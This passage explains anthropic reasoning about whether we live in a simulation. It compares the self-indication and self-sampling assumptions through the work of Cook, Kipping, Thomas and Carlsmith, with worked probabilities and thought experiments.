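Cook's main aim was to model how often civilizations arise and how they spread. As in Olson and Ord's model, no civilization can arise in space that others have taken over. Cook's evidence is that we appeared 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, on a planet that has been habitable for about 4.5 billion years and will remain so for about one billion more, and that we see no expanding civilizations.

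The report compares several assumptions about whom these civilizations simulate. Each changes the weight that SIA gives to a world.

| What expanding civilizations simulate | SIA multiplies the prior by |
|---|---|
| Nobody with our evidence | n |
| A fixed average number of histories each | q × n |
| Their own pasts, in proportion to their resources | q × n × V |
| A representative sample of civilizations, in proportion to their resources | (n/m) × F |

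Here m is the number of civilizations of all kinds that arise, and F is the fraction of space that expanding civilizations eventually fill.

With no simulations, Cook reproduces Olson and Ord's result, in which SIA divides the prior probability of each value of q by q. If each expanding civilization simulates a fixed number of histories, the weight gains a factor of q. Under Olson and Ord's assumptions this cancels the division:

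(P(q)/q) × q = P(q)

A low q leaves room for more civilizations like ours, but fewer of them simulate anyone, and the two effects cancel out. In the earlier example, you gave equal odds to half of all civilizations expanding and to one in a thousand expanding, and SIA made you 99.8% confident of the lower figure. Once you count these simulations, you go back to 50%.

This result is weaker than a trillion to one in favor of simulation because Cook assumes from the start that simulated people far outnumber unsimulated ones wherever expanding civilizations run simulations, and then asks what else SIA implies. The prior also excludes any q below 1%, which rules out worlds where only one civilization in a billion expands. If simulators mostly recreate their own pasts, SIA should favor worlds where civilizations like ours are more likely than others to expand, but the model can't represent such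 worlds because it gives every civilization in a world the same chance of expanding.

Simulations make much less difference to whether we are alone. Cook tried an optimistic, a middling and a pessimistic prior about how easily civilizations arise. Under SIA, the probability that ours is the only civilization in the observable universe is below 0.1% for all three priors, with or without simulations. The exception is when civilizations simulate their own pasts in proportion to their resources, which gives 0.2%. Under SSA, the probability is between 64% and 95%, depending on the prior, the reference class and the assumption about simulations.

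## Thomas and Carlsmith on how far to trust the result, 2020 to 2026

Without relying on SIA, David Kipping and Teruji Thomas each estimated how likely we are to be simulated. Kipping's estimate stays below 50%, while Thomas's can be close to certainty. They disagree about what probability an unsimulated person should assign to anyone ever running simulations, and SIA directly affects that probability.

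### Averaging over two hypotheses

The astronomer David Kipping (2020), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, objects to claims like Elon Musk's that the odds are a billion to one against our living in unsimulated reality, because they assume that simulations exist. Kipping merges Bostrom's first two alternatives into a "physical hypothesis", on which nobody ever simulates conscious people, and compares it with the hypothesis that somebody does. He gives each a prior of 50%.

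In Kipping's model, an unsimulated civilization runs a number of simulations, some of which run simulations of their own, and so on until the computing power runs out. If this produces N simulated realities, then N out of N + 1 realities are simulated. The average over the two hypotheses is

½ × 0 + ½ × N/(N + 1) = N/(2N + 2)

which is below 50% however large N is. It makes little difference that we have not run any such simulations ourselves, since the same is true of nearly every reality in the model.

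The 50% ceiling comes from the prior. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom suggested dividing our credence roughly evenly among the three alternatives, which would lower the ceiling to a third.

SIA gives a very different answer. If every reality contains the same number of people with our evidence, the probability that we are simulated is N/(N + 2), because there is one reality under the physical hypothesis and N + 1 under the other.

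| | Kipping's average | With SIA |
|---|---|---|
| You are simulated | N/(2N + 2) | N/(N + 2) |
| You are unsimulated, and simulations exist | 1/(2N + 2) | 1/(N + 2) |
| You are unsimulated, and no simulations exist | 1/2 | 1/(N + 2) |
| Chance that simulations exist, if you are unsimulated | 1/(N + 2) | 1/2 |

With a thousand simulations, the probability of being simulated is just under 50% on Kipping's method and 99.8% with SIA. The difference arises because, as the last row shows, people who learned they were unsimulated would have to conclude on Kipping's method that simulations almost certainly never exist, whereas under SIA they would return to their initial even odds that simulations exist.

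### Thomas's expected ratio

In *Simulation Expectation* (2021), a working paper whose revised version appeared in 2024, the philosopher Teruji Thomas starts from what an unsimulated person should expect. Thomas points out that it is hard to gather evidence about Bostrom's fraction if we might be simulated, because if we are, we have never seen the universe that runs the simulation. But if we are unsimulated, our ordinary evidence about computers and human motives describes the ground level of reality, and we can use it to estimate the ratio r of simulated to unsimulated people living on planets much like 21st-century Earth.

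Thomas then proves that

odds of being simulated ≥ Σ r × P(ratio is r, given that you are unsimulated)

The right-hand side is the expected ratio. The proof uses the same kind of indifference principle as Bostrom's argument, namely that if all you know is that you belong to this group and that the ratio is r, your odds of being simulated are r to 1. Thomas also assumes that the rest of your evidence makes little difference.

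In Thomas's example, an unsimulated person thinks there is a 90% chance that no one is simulated and a 10% chance that there are 100 simulated people for every unsimulated one. If being unsimulated gets 9 units of credence in the first kind of world and 1 unit in the second, indifference requires 100 units for being simulated in the second. The odds of being simulated are then 100 to 10, or 10 to 1, and they are higher if there are other ways to be simulated.

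Joe Carlsmith examines a more extreme version in his Oxford doctoral thesis, *A Stranger Priority* (2022). In it, an unsimulated person gives 1% credence to there being a billion simulated people for every unsimulated one, and 99% to there being no simulations. The same steps give 99 units to being unsimulated in a world without simulations, 1 unit to being unsimulated in a world with them, and a billion units to being simulated. The credence in being unsimulated is therefore below one in ten million.

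Carlsmith replies that you can revise the 1%. Before hearing the simulation argument, you might have been sure that you were unsimulated and 1% confident that your descendants would run a billion simulations. The argument shows that these beliefs are inconsistent. You could make them consistent by moving nearly all of the 1% to the possibility that you are simulated and leaving the 99% alone. You would then be 99% confident that you are unsimulated and that no simulations exist, but you would also have to accept that, if you are unsimulated, your descendants will almost certainly never run any.

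Kipping's average has the same consequence. Under SIA, however, Thomas's conclusion follows if both kinds of world have equally many unsimulated people, because the 1% then stays the same for anyone who assumes they are unsimulated. Carlsmith's reply does not assume SIA, although he prefers it to SSA.

Kipping and Thomas also disagree about what would follow if we began running such simulations ourselves. Kipping says we would then very probably be simulated, because running them would refute the physical hypothesis. Thomas answers that most simulated worlds may contain no simulations of their own. If simulators never allow simulated people to run simulations, only unsimulated people can run them, so running one would show that we are unsimulated.

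### Carlsmith's defense of SIA

Carlsmith thinks SIA has serious problems but that SSA has worse ones. For example, suppose a boulder is rolling toward a puppy, and you firmly intend to create a vast number of people unless it swerves. If it doesn't swerve, you will be one of the earliest people in an enormous population, which is very improbable under SSA. SSA therefore implies that you should expect the boulder to swerve.

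His positive case uses the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and experimenters toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday if it lands heads, and on both Monday and Tuesday if it lands tails, erasing her memory in between. Under SIA, the probability of heads when she wakes is 1/3, because there is one waking on heads and two on tails.

Carlsmith supports this answer with an argument from the philosophers Cian Dorr and Frank Arntzenius. Suppose the experimenters wake Beauty on both days however the coin lands. She should assign a probability of 1/4 to each combination of coin result and day. If she then learns that it is not Tuesday after heads, three equally likely combinations remain, and only one has heads.

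The same reasoning makes Beauty almost certain of tails if tails brings a trillion wakings. Carlsmith sees the presumptuous philosopher's confidence as the same result in a scientific setting. A coin toss fixes the prior in one case and a mass of scientific evidence fixes it in the other, but he doesn't see why that difference should matter. Anyone who accepts 1/3 and wants to avoid the extreme result has to explain why extra observers should count for less as their number grows.

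### Simulations under SSA

SIA favors worlds full of simulations, and Carlsmith adds that it most favors worlds whose simulators are intent on simulating you in particular. Under SSA, such worlds can lose probability. A civilization that can run simulations may have a huge population, and most of its citizens would know that they live in an advanced civilization. If they belong to your reference class and outnumber the simulated people, then seeing no advanced technology around you is evidence against that world.

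The three worlds from the earlier example show how large the effect can be. Suppose that a civilization that survives goes on to have 100,000 times as many unsimulated people as it had in its early history, and that all of them are in your reference class. In the table, one unit is the number of people in one early history.

| World | Prior | People with our evidence | Later citizens | Weight under SSA |
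|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction first | 45% | 1 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Survival without simulations | 45% | 1 | 100,000 | 0.0000045 |
| Survival with simulations | 10% | 1,001 | 100,000 | 0.00099 |

Under SSA, your credence in being simulated falls from 10% to about 0.2%. Almost all of the lost probability shifts to extinction, as in the doomsday argument. But among worlds where civilization survives, the probability of simulations rises from 18% to over 99%, because the simulated people make a life that appears to come early in history less unusual.

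SSA can even raise your overall credence that you are simulated. If there are only 100 units of later citizens, simulated people outnumber them ten to one, and the credence rises from 10% to about 17%. So SSA and SIA can both favor simulation, but under SSA the effect depends on how many later citizens there are and whether they belong in the reference class. If the class includes only people with our evidence, the credence stays at 10%.

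### Would simulated people share your exact evidence?

SIA counts only people with your evidence, and your evidence includes details like the books on your shelf. Far-future historians could not reconstruct all those details, so it may seem that none of their simulated people would count.

Grace's argument faced a similar objection about the details of life on Earth, and the same answer works here. You don't know whether your bookshelf is in the original history or in one of the inaccurate copies, and a world with 1,001 histories has 1,001 times as many chances to produce that bookshelf as a world with one.

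Carlsmith makes a similar point with a thought experiment. You are a scientist in a white room, about to press a button that will create a billion simulated people with exactly your present experiences. In the simulations, the button does nothing. Carlsmith would not feel confident that he was the unsimulated scientist. Now suppose the scanner used to make the copies can't capture the random specks of light in your visual field, so each simulated person sees different ones. You then learn from a note on the scanner that a student has fixed this fault. It would be odd if the note made a large difference to whether you think you are simulated.

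Carlsmith extends this to a government that promises to simulate only squid-like people with tentacles. You have hands, so you are not one of those simulations, but another species might be simulating humans who wrongly expect to simulate squid-like people. He sees no reason to think, before looking at the evidence, that humans are more likely to be the simulators than the simulated. He concedes that many people find this case less convincing.

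The reply assumes that simulated histories are about as likely as unsimulated ones to contain lives like yours. In the earlier example, SIA gave a 99% credence in being simulated when there were 1,000 simulated histories. If each of those is a hundred times less likely than an unsimulated history to contain someone with your evidence, the credence drops to 50%. With a million such histories, it would be 99.9%. An ordinary life is also weak evidence against being simulated because, as Thomas notes, dull people could be part of a whole-world simulation made for the sake of interesting ones.

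A harder version of the objection depends on what counts as evidence. Suppose your evidence is everything you know, and you know that the universe is over ten billion years old and mostly lifeless. Simulators would probably fake this, since simulating only a small inhabited region takes less computation. Their simulated people would not know what you know, so they would lack your evidence and SIA would not count them.

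One answer to the objection is that your evidence includes only how things appear, which would be the same in a simulation. Thomas prefers to keep the view that evidence is knowledge, and suggests that we may not know how old the universe is. If appearances alone make it highly likely that we are simulated, they also make it unlikely that the universe is as old and empty as it looks. Thomas admits to having no compelling argument that we therefore don't know these things. So someone who thinks that unsimulated people have better evidence than simulated people with the same experiences can still make the objection.

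### Evidence that simulations are impossible

Suppose scientists begin with even odds on whether a computer could produce a conscious mind. They run a test that has a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong, and the result is that no computer could. If conscious simulations would mean a trillion times as many people with your evidence, the odds under SIA are still a thousand to one that the test was wrong. With enough simulated people, SIA can outweigh any evidence short of certainty.

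Carlsmith compares this to Pascal's mugging, a problem in decision theory in which a stranger promises a reward so enormous that even a tiny chance of it seems worth paying whatever he asks. In the SIA version, the number of people with your evidence under a hypothesis can grow faster than you can lower the hypothesis's prior. One such hypothesis is that an unimaginably large number of hidden realms overlap with ours, all full of people having exactly your experience.

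He answers that we don't give up expected utility theory, or the idea that saving more lives is better, just because someone can invent a promise to save an absurd number of lives. A solution to that problem might also work for SIA. This is a reason not to reject SIA immediately, but it doesn't make the extreme results believable. A solution that limited the influence of huge numbers could also remove much of the support for simulation, because that support depends on a huge number.

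The problem also weakens Shulman and Xu's conclusion for people who accept SIA. Carlsmith doubts that SIA, applied to all possible worlds, would most favor one where a civilization simulates many people at our stage. A world of hidden realms, or one that keeps repeating your present moment, could contain far more people with your evidence. In some of these worlds the extra people are not simulated, so favoring worlds with more observers need not favor the simulation hypothesis.

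Carlsmith also says that nobody should be certain of SIA. Suppose you give equal credence to SIA and to SSA with a reference class of people who share your evidence. In the earlier example with 1,000 simulated histories, SIA gave 99% and SSA gave 10%, so your credence would be the average, just under 55%. Adding more simulated people could not raise it above 55%, because SSA with this reference class doesn't favor a hypothesis for containing more of them, and its answer would stay at about 10%.

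### Infinite worlds

If SIA favors a world with more observers, it favors an infinite number over any finite one. Carlsmith thinks the best version of SIA makes us certain that the universe contains infinitely many people with our evidence. Cosmologists have not ruled out a finite universe, so this certainty looks unjustified.

In its defense, he suggests thinking of yourself as drawn from an infinite pool of possible people. A finite number of draws would have no chance of picking you, so your existence would rule out a finite world. Carlsmith doesn't find this very comforting, partly because it relies on a strange picture of how people come to exist.

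If we are certain that the world is infinite, we also can't use SIA to compare one infinite world with another. Suppose God flips a coin and creates an endless line of people. On heads, one person in every million has a red jacket and the rest have blue. On tails, everyone has red. You see that yours is red, which ought to be strong evidence for tails. But infinitely many people have red jackets either way, so applying SIA multiplies both priors by infinity and gives no answer. The same problem prevents us from comparing a universe where civilizations die out with one full of simulations if both are infinite.

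One fix is to count people per unit of space. In the jacket case, the density of red jackets would be a million times as high under tails, so SIA would favor tails by that factor. A universe with 1,001 histories in each region would have 1,001 times the weight of a universe with one history per region. The earlier calculations would still hold, with densities in place of totals.

Carlsmith points out that a density may not exist, and that it can change when people move around. The same infinite population of simulated and unsimulated people could be arranged with a thousand simulated people for each unsimulated one, or the other way round, without adding or removing anybody. It is hard to see why their positions should affect how likely you are to be simulated.

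Infinity is a problem for SSA too, because the share of the reference class with your evidence becomes infinity divided by infinity. Bostrom's fraction and Thomas's ratio also need finite populations or some way of measuring infinite ones. A solution to this shared problem might also work for SIA. But SIA has one disadvantage against its rivals, because someone who rejects it can still give some credence to a finite universe, where the counting works. Carlsmith is unsure what SIA implies about the real world and advises caution in applying it.

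### Bostrom's argument without SIA

Rejecting SIA removes the extra weight for worlds with many simulations, but it doesn't make it reasonable to believe that you are an unsimulated person in such a world. In the white room, you know what the button does, but it is hard to tell which scientist you are. This is still hard if there is only a 10% chance that you will press it. If you think there is a 10% chance that a billion simulated copies exist, you can't also be practically certain that you are not one of them.

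Carlsmith considers someone who is sure they are not simulated but assigns a 20% probability to most people with early-looking lives being simulated. Without SIA, this person can make these beliefs consistent in several ways.

| Change to the original beliefs | Credence in being simulated |
|---|---|
| Reject the possibility that most such people are simulated | About 0% |
| Keep the 20%, and accept that you are simulated if it is true | About 20% |
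| Do this with 80% of your credence, and give the rest to being simulated in a universe where our estimates of computing power are wrong | About 36% |
| Keep the 20% even on the assumption that you are unsimulated | Nearly 100% |

Carlsmith doesn't know which of the three options is right. Rejecting the possibility preserves our ordinary picture of the world, but it resembles deciding that the button must be broken because otherwise you would probably be simulated. Keeping the 20% as an unsimulated person's estimate leads to Thomas's near-certainty. The third option allows that, if we are simulated, we can infer little from our physics about the computers outside.
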